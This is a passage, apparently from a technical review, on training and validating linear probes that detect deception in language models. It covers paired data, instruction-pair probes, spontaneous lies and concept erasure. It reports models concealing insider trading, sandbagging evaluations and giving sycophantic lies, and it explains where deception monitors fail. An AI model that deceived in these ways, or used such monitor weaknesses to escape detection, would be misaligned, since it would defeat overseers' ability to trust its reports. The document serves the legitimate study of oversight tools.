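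**Matched words.** Finally, the developer has an assistant read a log of software tests and report the result. There are two logs and two possible replies:

| | Reply: "All the tests passed." | Reply: "Two tests failed." |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows that every test passed | Honest | Deceptive |
| The log shows two failures | Deceptive | Honest |

If the set used only the first reply, a probe could take a shortcut and score any log with failures as deceptive. With all four combinations, each log and each reply appears in one deceptive pair and one honest pair. A probe that adds a score for the log to a score for the reply would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as would any monitor that reads only the reply. To do better, a monitor has to use the relation between the log and the reply. The developer could build similar sets from a medicine's safety leaflet and a company's accounts.

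If the test requires exact wording, the developer may have to insert the replies to get all four combinations, but then the model hasn't chosen to deceive anyone. If the model writes the replies itself, a false report may be a misreading of the log rather than a lie, so the developer must also ask the model what the log shows in a setting where it has no reason to lie.

A detector can pass separate checks by using a different cue in each. For example, it could infer the label from the source model in the held-out-subject test and from the subject in the same-source control. The developer can prevent this by holding out a subject and comparing only transcripts from the same model in the same test. With three subjects, two models and two labels, that takes 12 groups of transcripts, each large enough to give a reliable score.

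## Training on pairs that share their content

The five checks for leakage come after training, when the detector may already rely on the wrong cue. Collecting the training data in pairs, each with a deceptive and an honest example on the same subject, can prevent this. Anything the two examples share can't help to tell them apart, so pairing also covers subjects that nobody listed, unlike balancing the classes by subject label.

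A simple model shows how this works for a linear probe. Suppose the activations of the two examples in pair i are

deceptive: cᵢ + d + noise

honest: cᵢ + noise

Here cᵢ is the contribution of the shared content and d is the effect of whatever separates the two classes. Subtracting the honest activation from the deceptive one in each pair removes cᵢ, and averaging the differences over many pairs leaves roughly d, which can serve as the probe's weights.

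The method has two limits. First, d includes every consistent difference within the pairs, whether or not it relates to deception. Second, the content cancels completely only if it contributes equally to both examples. If lying about medicine changes the activations differently from lying about code, d averages these changes over the subjects in the training data.

### Authors in the same conversation

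Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, applied this idea to authorship verification, using Reddit comments. Each of their 210,000 training examples consisted of an anchor comment, another comment by the same author, and one by a different author. They kept the first two comments fixed and varied the source of the third, which was either a random comment, one from the same forum as the anchor, or one from the same conversation. The table gives the AUROC of the resulting models, all based on RoBERTa.

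| Source of different-author comments in training | Test: anywhere | Test: same forum | Test: same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same forum | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| No authorship training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Training without topic control raised AUROC by 0.18 on the easiest test but by only 0.05 on the hardest, so the model probably learned mostly topic. Training on same-conversation pairs raised AUROC by 0.16 on the hardest test.

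Same-conversation pairs can introduce a new shortcut. In these data, every different-author pair shared a conversation, but only 27% of the same-author pairs did, so sharing a conversation became a sign of different authors. A classifier that recognized conversations perfectly and used only this cue would have an AUROC of about 0.87 on the same-conversation test and 0.37 on the test with comments from anywhere. The trained model scored 0.69 and 0.71, so it can't have relied on the cue much. A deception dataset could have the same flaw if paired lies and honest answers shared a scenario but pairs of lies rarely did.

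Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether the models matched sentences by style rather than content. Given an informal sentence, for example, a model had to choose between an informal sentence about something else and a formal paraphrase of the original. RoBERTa chose by style 5% of the time before authorship training, 24% after training without topic control, and 42% after training on same-conversation triples, so even the best model chose by content more often than by style.

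Part of the reason may be that people in the same conversation still say different things. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one comment mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors, and a model can learn this from content alone. When the researchers grouped comments using the best model, the clearest patterns were missing final punctuation, lower-case "i", line breaks and the shape of the apostrophe. The apostrophe's shape may depend on the writer's phone or keyboard, so even a cue unrelated to topic may not reflect how someone writes.

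### Synthetic paraphrases

*StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) generated matched texts instead of looking for them. GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features, such as active voice, contractions and emoji. The two sentences in each pair had nearly the same meaning, but one lacked the feature or had less of it. Human annotators agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time.

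The researchers combined these sentences into about 320,000 triplets. In one, the anchor is an active sentence about a designer leather item, the positive example is an active sentence about tropical diseases, and the negative example is the first sentence rewritten in the passive. The model, f, turns each sentence into an embedding, and training reduces

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1)

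where a, p and n are the anchor, positive and negative sentences. A model that groups sentences by subject might put the two leather sentences at a squared distance of 0.2 and the two active sentences at 0.9. The loss would then be 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. It reaches zero only when the active sentences are closer together than the leather sentences by at least 0.1. In half of the triplets, the negative sentence has different content from the anchor, so the model also learns to distinguish styles across subjects.

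On an extended version of the style-or-content test, a model trained only on synthetic triplets scored 0.31 and one trained on an equal mixture of synthetic and Reddit triplets scored 0.29, compared with 0.22 for Wegmann and colleagues' model. (The last figure is lower than the 42% above mainly because Patel and colleagues gave five features equal weight, while formality and complexity dominated the earlier average.)

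The improvement depended partly on which features were in the training data. When Patel and colleagues removed the six features closest to those in the test, the synthetic model's score fell from 0.31 to 0.22, and its score on contractions fell from 0.22 to zero. Training on pairs with the same content keeps a model from relying on subject matter, but the model may still learn only the particular contrasts in those pairs, so a deception probe trained on a few kinds of lie could fail on others.

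### The cost of removing content

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets related to style. The table shows three of the models, with scores out of 100. Content independence is the share of cases in which a model matches texts by style despite a distractor on the same topic. Retrieval measures how highly the model ranks another text by the same author. The last two columns give AUROC for authorship verification when topic can help and when it can't.

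| Model and training | Content independence | Retrieval | Verification, topic helps | Verification, topic can't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD, no topic control | 10.57 | 77.64 | 86.60 | 61.23 |
| Wegmann and colleagues, same-conversation pairs | 32.31 | 45.87 | 79.39 | 65.56 |
| StyleDistance, synthetic and Reddit triplets | 44.23 | 49.61 | 75.52 | 62.18 |

LUAR-CRUD is much better at retrieval, where authors tend to return to the same topics, but slightly worse when topic can't help identify them. Content control may not explain the whole retrieval gap, because the models differ in other ways. For example, Wang notes that LUAR combines excerpts from several of an author's texts. Part of StyleDistance's lead over Wegmann and colleagues' model in content independence comes from overlap between StyleDistance's training data and the test. Without the two overlapping datasets, the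 lead is about 2 points instead of 12.

Favorite topics help identify an anonymous author, so removing them discards useful evidence. A deception monitor loses less when topics are removed, because a question about finance doesn't make a particular answer deceptive.

### The instruction-pair probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter form of matching to deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Their probe, often called the Apollo probe after the research organization Apollo Research, learns from pairs in which the reply is the same word for word. Natarajan and colleagues describe the procedure, which they also used:

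1. Choose a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Write two prompts. One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive".
3. Insert the statement after each prompt as if the model had written it, and run the model on both versions.
4. Record the activations at one layer for each token of the statement except the last five, which usually settle whether it is true.
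5. Train a logistic regression classifier to predict which prompt came before the statement.

The two examples match in subject, length, wording and truth, so every difference between their activations comes from the change in the prompt. Authorship researchers cannot control for content nearly this tightly with real writers.

However, the pairs differ in the instruction, which is only a stand-in for deception. Neither example contains a lie that the model chose to tell, whereas the paired texts in authorship do have different authors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* quotes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as saying that the inserted facts "contain no actual deception".

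The probe nevertheless transferred well to realistic deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* puts the AUROCs in the original experiments at 0.96 to 0.999. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed on an evaluation. These tasks have little in common with one-sentence facts, so the probe can't have succeeded by recognizing the subject of its training data. It could still have relied on features of the scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the score depended partly on whether a scenario was related to deception, and Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

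Later results were less consistent. In Al Zami and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, a similar probe did well on insider trading at one layer and worse than chance at another. Natarajan and colleagues tested the default prompts on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and found an AUROC of only 0.518 for deliberate underperformance. The AUROC was 0.374 on questions from the honesty benchmark MASK that pressured the model to deny facts it knew, so the probe usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

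### How much the prompts and the facts matter

Natarajan and colleagues compared the 2,000 probes using analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in a result is associated with each factor. If probes trained with one pair of prompts average 0.9 and those trained with another average 0.5, the prompts account for a large share of the variation. The table gives the full results for the original model and a larger one.

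| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The researchers conclude from these shares that such probes detect intent and not content. A small share for the facts is expected when both examples in each pair contain the same statement, but a factor's share also depends on how widely an experiment varies it. The 11 alternative sets of facts included comparisons, causes, negations and procedures, but no long conversations, stories or records of an agent's work, so the result applies to one narrow kind of content.

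One of the alternative sets had no facts, and the probe learned from the formatting tokens around an empty reply. Natarajan and colleagues don't give a separate score for this set, but its average score can't have been very different from the others, or the training data would have explained more of the variance. If a probe can learn about as much from an empty reply as from a statement, it is probably learning mainly from the prompt.

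The choice of tests may have increased the share attributed to the prompts. The researchers compared the probes on 50 examples from each of three datasets, and in at least two of these the lies followed explicit requests to lie. A probe that recognizes such requests would do well on those datasets, but how well would depend on the wording of its training prompts. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects the intent to deceive from one that detects an instruction to lie.

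### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery. For concealment, they instructed the model to be transparent about the basis for its claims in the honest prompt, and to hide how it knows things or leave out relevant context in the dishonest one. Seven control pairs described behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking and role-play.

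On ten datasets, the default probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen using separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the targeted probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On the MASK questions about known facts, a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 instead of 0.374.

The 0.797 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. In a fairer check, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. This shows that particular probes suit particular datasets, but the datasets differ in scenario and format as well as in kind of deception, and any of these differences could explain the result.

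Natarajan and colleagues then generated new scenarios for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the default one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight. However, they produced the deceptive replies with prompts that told the model to use that kind of deception, worded differently from the training prompts. A probe that had learned to recognize an instruction to conceal something would also pass this test.

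The control pairs provide better evidence that the probes respond to something about deception. When the researchers clustered the probes by their scores, the control probes, such as those for jokes and role-play, formed a separate group from the deception probes. If the deception probes detected any unusual instruction, they should score replies much as the control probes do. Within the deception group, scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85, so these six probably detect nearly the same thing.

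### Deceiving, or being told to deceive

Whether an experiment can separate these two possibilities depends on how often the model obeys. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calculates how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied":

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is the share of replies that are lies after the honest instruction, and d_deceptive is the share after the deceptive one. The formula assumes equal numbers of each instruction and that every reply is either true or false. If the model always obeys, then γ is 1 and the two labels are identical, so no test on that data can show which one the probe has learned. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to deceive, so its γ was 0.785.

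The informative cases are those where the instruction and behavior labels disagree, as when a model tells the truth after being told to lie. If the labels agree in a fraction γ of trials, collecting 25 such cases takes 25/(1 − γ) trials on average, which is 100 at γ = 0.75 but 2,500 at γ = 0.99. A very obedient model therefore produces clean training labels but very few cases that could show that a probe has learned the instruction instead of the behavior.

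The game mentioned earlier provided some of these cases, because Gemma 2 9B sometimes disobeyed the instruction to lie. Probes trained to recognize the deceptive instruction were tested on whether they ranked lies as more deceptive than truthful replies when the model had been told to lie in both cases. Only two of the five wordings of the instruction produced enough replies of each kind. The AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080, so with the second wording the probe nearly always ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. These probes read the activations just before the answer, whereas the Apollo probe averages over the reply, so the result doesn't show that the Apollo probe would do equally badly.

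Von Klinski and colleagues tested the Apollo probe more directly, using the characters with false beliefs described earlier. The table compares it with two probes trained on other kinds of contrast. The role-play version, also by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, was trained on examples about characters who have a reason to lie or to tell the truth. The other was trained on DolusChat, a dataset by Cundy and Gleave that pairs a true and a false reply to the same prompt and question.

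| Probe | Main contrast in training | Answers under their own prompts | Both answers under the character's prompt | Correct answer in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instruction pairs | The instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | The character's motive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat | The reply | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

The instruction-pair probe no longer appeared to work once the true and false answers followed the same prompt. Much of its original score of 0.862 must therefore have come from the difference between the prompts. The DolusChat probe's score hardly changed, presumably because the two examples in each of its training pairs already shared a prompt, so the probe could not have learned to rely on prompt differences.

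Training on pairs that share a prompt created a different shortcut. Honest replies in DolusChat repeat information from the system prompt and dishonest ones contradict it, so a probe can learn to treat any departure from the prompt as a lie. This would explain why the probe scored only 0.032 when the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. It may also help explain the default probe's result on MASK, where an honest reply often means abandoning an assigned role, as in the Boeing spokesperson example.

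### Deception without an instruction

Testing probes on lies that nobody requested avoids the problem of obedience. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that stated a fact and then asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, fabricate something or omit something. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so. Another language model then judged whether the reply was deceptive. The table gives AUROC and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies.

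| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

A probe that had learned only to recognize an instruction should score about 0.5 when no instruction is present. The instructed probe scored much higher, even though it was trained on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The instruction therefore seems to produce an internal state that also occurs when the model misleads someone without being told to.

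The two kinds of deception still differ inside the model. Luikham calculated the average difference between deceptive and honest activations in each set and compared the two resulting directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Two random directions would typically give about 0.011. A cosine of 0.519 is an angle of about 59 degrees, so the directions overlap substantially but also differ considerably.

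Probes trained to identify the type of deception transferred much less well. Those trained on instructed examples recognized 99.5% of the honest replies in the spontaneous set, but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous examples recognized at least 92% of each category in the instructed set. A likely reason is that a probe trained on instructed examples can rely on the instruction, whereas one trained on spontaneous examples has to use features that occur in both sets. Luikham suggests two other possibilities, that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces or that its noisier labels make a probe less likely to rely on features of one setting.

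Luikham also subtracted the instructed fabrication direction from the model's activations. This made 96.55% of the spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The result suggests that the direction affects whether the model deceives, though the test used only a few fabrications.

These results are more encouraging than those in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, where detectors did poorly without an inserted instruction. Luikham tested one model on scenarios written by another model. Each prompt stated the relevant fact, so a deceptive reply departed from the prompt, which may have made it easier to detect than a lie about something the model learned in training. The judge also disagreed with a human rater on 15% of fabrication ratings and 18% of omission ratings.

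### False alarms on fiction and role-play

Natarajan and colleagues report that Parrack and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-pair probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues saw the same problem with fiction when they examined the default probe's scores. If these probes detected deceptive intent, they should give stories low scores, because a novelist who invents a murder isn't trying to make readers believe that it happened.

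The 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B suggests that the dishonest prompt may prepare the model to say something other than a plain fact. Writing fiction or playing a character would have a similar effect, which would explain these false alarms. They are harder to explain if the probe merely recognizes an instruction to deceive, since a request for a story contains no such instruction. The word "pretend" can't be responsible by itself either, because it appears in both default training prompts.

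This explanation also fits Luikham's results. A model that spontaneously fabricates an answer is also departing from the facts it has, so a probe for such departures would catch many real lies but raise false alarms on stories. Luikham's tests compared deceptive replies with honest answers to factual questions. Including fiction among the honest examples would help separate deceiving from inventing.

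### Something always has to differ

The two examples in a training pair cannot differ only in deception. A model's weights and the text it processes determine its activations, so the same model given the same prompt and reply produces identical activations, which no probe can tell apart. The text of the two examples must therefore differ, and the probe can use that difference as a shortcut instead of detecting deception.

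However, a developer can vary how the two examples in a pair differ. Some pairs could have the same reply after different instructions, and others different replies to the same prompt. In a third group, the honest reply could be the disobedient one, as in the training data that von Klinski and colleagues designed. A probe that relied on only one of these differences would fail on many of its training examples.

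Pairs that include spontaneous lies would probably be the most useful, because Luikham's probes transferred well from them. They are also the hardest to collect. Luikham obtained relatively few such lies, and the researcher has to judge whether each reply is deceptive because the prompt doesn't determine the label. The remaining option is to keep the text the same and change the model, as with the two differently trained models that both deny having a hidden goal.

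## Separating general from subject-specific directions in activations

Pairing keeps content out of a probe through the choice of training examples. A developer can also use unbalanced data and remove the content from the activations before the probe reads them. This works only if the model represents properties such as subject matter and deception in a form simple enough to separate. Most research on probes assumes that models represent these properties as directions in the activations.

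### How a probe can mix two directions

An activation vector is a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers, so the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lie in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A set of weights w defines a direction in that space, and the weighted sum w · h measures how far along that direction an activation vector h lies. Truth lies along a direction if a model's activations on true statements are usually further along it than its activations on false ones.

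Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions of this kind. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their probes with a classifier given only the wording. Both were trained on statements about cities, some of them negated, and tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The wording classifier was right half the time, while the probes reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama 2.

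A direction that tracks truth may not track deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes earlier experiments on probes trained on cases where a model answers truthfully, so the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give. When the model answered untruthfully, probes at the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but those at later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

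Lying about a company's debts might change the activations in two ways, one common to lies on every subject (g) and one specific to finance (s). A probe trained on financial lies can use g, s or any mixture of them, but only g would help it detect a lie about medicine. Al Zami and colleagues point out that many directions fit the training set when it has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, so the data may not determine which mixture the probe learns. The probe can also pick up the subject itself, because even honest conversations about finance and medicine have different activations. Concept erasure addresses this second problem by changing the activations so that a linear classifier can no longer identify the subject from them.

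### A two-dimensional example

A hypothetical model has only two activations. The first, x, averages +1 on transcripts about finance and −1 on all others. The second, y, averages +1 on deceptive transcripts and −1 on honest ones. Each has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal probe uses only y, and its AUROC is 0.92 regardless of subject.

In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, finance is the subject of 90% of the deceptive transcripts and 10% of the honest ones. A linear probe fitted to the labels by least squares gives a score proportional to y + 0.59x. It uses x because y is noisy and the subject provides extra evidence. Its AUROC is 0.96 on data like the training set, but 0.73 if the association between finance and deception is reversed.

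### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, here the subject. If the classifier's weights are w, INLP then changes every activation vector to

h′ = h − w (w · h)/(w · w)

This makes the classifier's weighted sum zero for every input. A new classifier may still detect the subject along another direction, so INLP repeats both steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on embeddings of words associated with men and words associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first and was right 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds. A small neural network was still right 85.0% of the time, because INLP only blocks linear classifiers.

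In the two-dimensional example, the best linear classifier for the subject is proportional to x + 0.59y, since deception is also evidence that a transcript is about finance. Removing this direction leaves only y − 0.59x, which detects deception with an AUROC of 0.73. The subject can still be partly predicted from this value, because finance transcripts average 0.21 and the others average −0.21. A second round of removal therefore eliminates the only remaining direction, including its information about deception.

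Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found the same problem in real language models. They applied INLP to classifiers that already ignored the unwanted property, so removing only that property would not have affected them. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property to remove was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever these words were correlated with contradiction, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing.

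Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested it on artificial sentences in which the label and the unwanted property agreed 80% of the time. The classifier had previously ignored the unwanted property, but INLP made it depend on that property. By the round in which accuracy began to drop, changing the property moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

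### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023). They proved that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the label. A linear score's average over a group equals the score of the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector also have the same average score.

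Several transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the part that is correlated with the label, and Σ^(1/2) reverses the rescaling. For a label with two values, the formula simplifies to

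r(h) = h − δ × [δ · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δ · Σ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two groups' average vectors. LEACE measures the subject with the best linear classifier, whose weights are Σ⁻¹δ, but subtracts along δ. INLP subtracts along the classifier's own weights, which is why it can leave some of the difference behind.

LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase information about 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of that information, whereas LEACE erased all the linearly readable information by removing 17 dimensions.

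### What erasure costs when subject and deception are correlated

Most of the finance transcripts in the example are deceptive, so the average difference δ between finance and other transcripts partly reflects deception. It is proportional to (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0), and LEACE leaves only the combination y − 0.8x. The table gives the average of y − 0.8x for each group.

| Group | Transcripts | Average of y | Average of y − 0.8x |
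|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, finance | 450 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive, other subjects | 50 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Honest, finance | 50 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Honest, other subjects | 450 | −1 | −0.2 |

The erasure has worked as defined, because finance transcripts and other transcripts now both average 0. But the two largest groups, which were 2 units apart on y, are now only 0.4 apart, and the AUROC for deception falls from 0.92 to 0.64. Among the deceptive transcripts alone, those about finance average 1.6 lower than the rest, so the subject can still be detected there.

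He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this dilemma is unavoidable. If the wanted label is associated with the unwanted one, erasing the unwanted label from the data as a whole must either destroy the linear signal for the wanted label or leave the unwanted one readable within at least one class. They also estimated the loss. For pairs that follow the association, such as a deceptive finance transcript and an honest one about something else, the AUROC after erasure is

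Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Δ is the separation, in standard deviations, between deceptive and honest transcripts on the same subject. β is the share of finance transcripts that are deceptive minus the share of other transcripts that are deceptive. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and that Δ is the same for both subjects. Here β is 0.8 and Δ is 1.56 after erasure, so the AUROC for these pairs is only 0.59.

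In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed an eraser that preserves the covariance between the activations and the wanted label, unless the wanted and erased labels lie along the same direction. They also proved that if a new linear classifier is trained after erasure with no penalty on large weights, its predictions are the same for all erasers that remove the same directions. Their method can help an existing probe without retraining, but it doesn't recover the information that a newly trained probe would need.

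A better solution is to remove only the differences between subjects found among examples of the same class. He et al. adapted LEACE to do this, and Ravfogel et al. had already suggested training each INLP classifier on examples from a single class. In the two-dimensional example, finance transcripts differ from others of the same class only in x, so the adapted LEACE removes x, keeps y and preserves the AUROC of 0.92. He et al. tested it on chest X-rays, where chest tubes were strongly associated with a collapsed lung (β was about 0.77). It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost.

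The method needs honest and deceptive examples for both subjects, so it can't be used if every lie is about finance. A developer could estimate the subject difference from honest transcripts alone, which are easy to collect, but would have to assume that the difference is the same in deceptive ones.

Ordinary LEACE reduces accuracy only slightly when the subject and the label are weakly associated. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings of short biographies, and accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports that erasing a document's language never made it harder to find its translation. But a probe gains little from using the subject when the association is weak, so these are the cases where a deception monitor least needs erasure.

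### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Erasing the subject removes what financial conversations have in common, but not a change in the activations that occurs only when a model lies about finance. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, investigated how far truth directions are shared between kinds of statement. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds:

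- definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as inferences from one premise to another
- fictional, such as Frodo carrying the Ring
- ethical, where the model says whether an action is wrong

Each of the first four sets has about 1,200 statements, half of them false, and the ethical set has 4,000 examples.

A sixth dataset covers sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to find out what it believed. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted the reply as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user favored the model's original answer and the model kept it.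 The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest replies.

Some of these replies may not be lies. The model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident, so it may sometimes have deferred to an expert on a question it was unsure about. The researchers partly addressed this by keeping only confident answers or, in another version, only cases where the original answer was correct, and the results were similar.

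The seventh dataset reverses the user's expectation with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. Ying and colleagues labeled the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. The test separates factual truth from what the user asked for, but a lie is usually defined by what the speaker believes, so a failure here is weak evidence that a probe would miss ordinary lies.

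Ying and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using activations from a middle layer averaged over each reply. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth generally did well on the other four, and the definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer was also poor in the opposite direction, and the probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

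The reversed labels explain some of this. If that probe had learned only to flag true statements, it would rank the ordinary datasets backwards, as it mostly did. But the reversed labels can't explain the 0.55, because a probe that tracked only factual falsehood would score near 0 on data where the true statements count as lies. The dishonest prompt must have changed the activations that the probes relied on.

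Other experiments suggest that truth directions depend on the prompt and the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements scored 0.96 on simple facts, while a probe trained on a different set of arithmetic statements transferred weakly. Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved when the model was prompted to judge whether statements were true, but still failed on harder tasks.

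### Predicting which probes will transfer

To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained on different datasets. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for only 56% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56). They then used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

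Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 on one axis and 1 on another, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree. The Mahalanobis version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first axis. Real activations are similarly uneven. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied varied to a useful extent along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions.

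The Mahalanobis version accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer. This is partly to be expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the target dataset separates its lies from its truths almost perfectly, so any probe with strongly correlated scores will also do well on that dataset. The measure also requires a probe trained on labeled examples from the target dataset, so a developer can't use it to predict performance on a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

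The gap between sycophancy and the other datasets may come partly from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the truth datasets scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe developed before this training might therefore become less reliable after it.

### What joint training shows

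Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains, including insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. It did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it.

The result shows that one set of weights can work for every domain in the training data. A probe could achieve this without the model having a common representation of lying, by adding together several domain-specific directions. Suppose there are ten domains, and lying in each shifts the activations by 8 standard deviations along a direction at right angles to the other nine. A probe that gives the ten directions equal weight has an AUROC of 0.96 in every domain. In an eleventh domain, whose direction is at right angles to all ten, the probe's AUROC is 0.5.

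This can't be the whole explanation for the five kinds of truth, which must share something because probes trained on one already worked on the others. For sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, which transferred poorly, the joint probe may simply have added directions specific to them. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility when discussing why the general direction is bad at changing the model's behavior.

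The joint probe could also have learned a cue that several datasets share. In four of the truth datasets, the user asks for a fact, so false statements disobey the request, whereas in the expectation-inverted dataset the true statements do. A probe that detected disobedience could do well on all five, as von Klinski and colleagues found with other probes. It could not detect sycophantic lying this way, because the lie gives the user the answer they prefer.

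Training probes on more domains still seems to help. Ying and colleagues cite Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection. A developer can test for this by leaving a whole kind of lie out of the training data and checking whether the probe detects it.

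### Extracting general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used INLP in two stages to look for general and domain-specific directions. In the first stage, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process, which gave a series of general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction was least accurate on logical statements (0.85) and most accurate on insider trading (1.00). They also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they trained a probe on each domain separately, using the activations that remained after these removals. These probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

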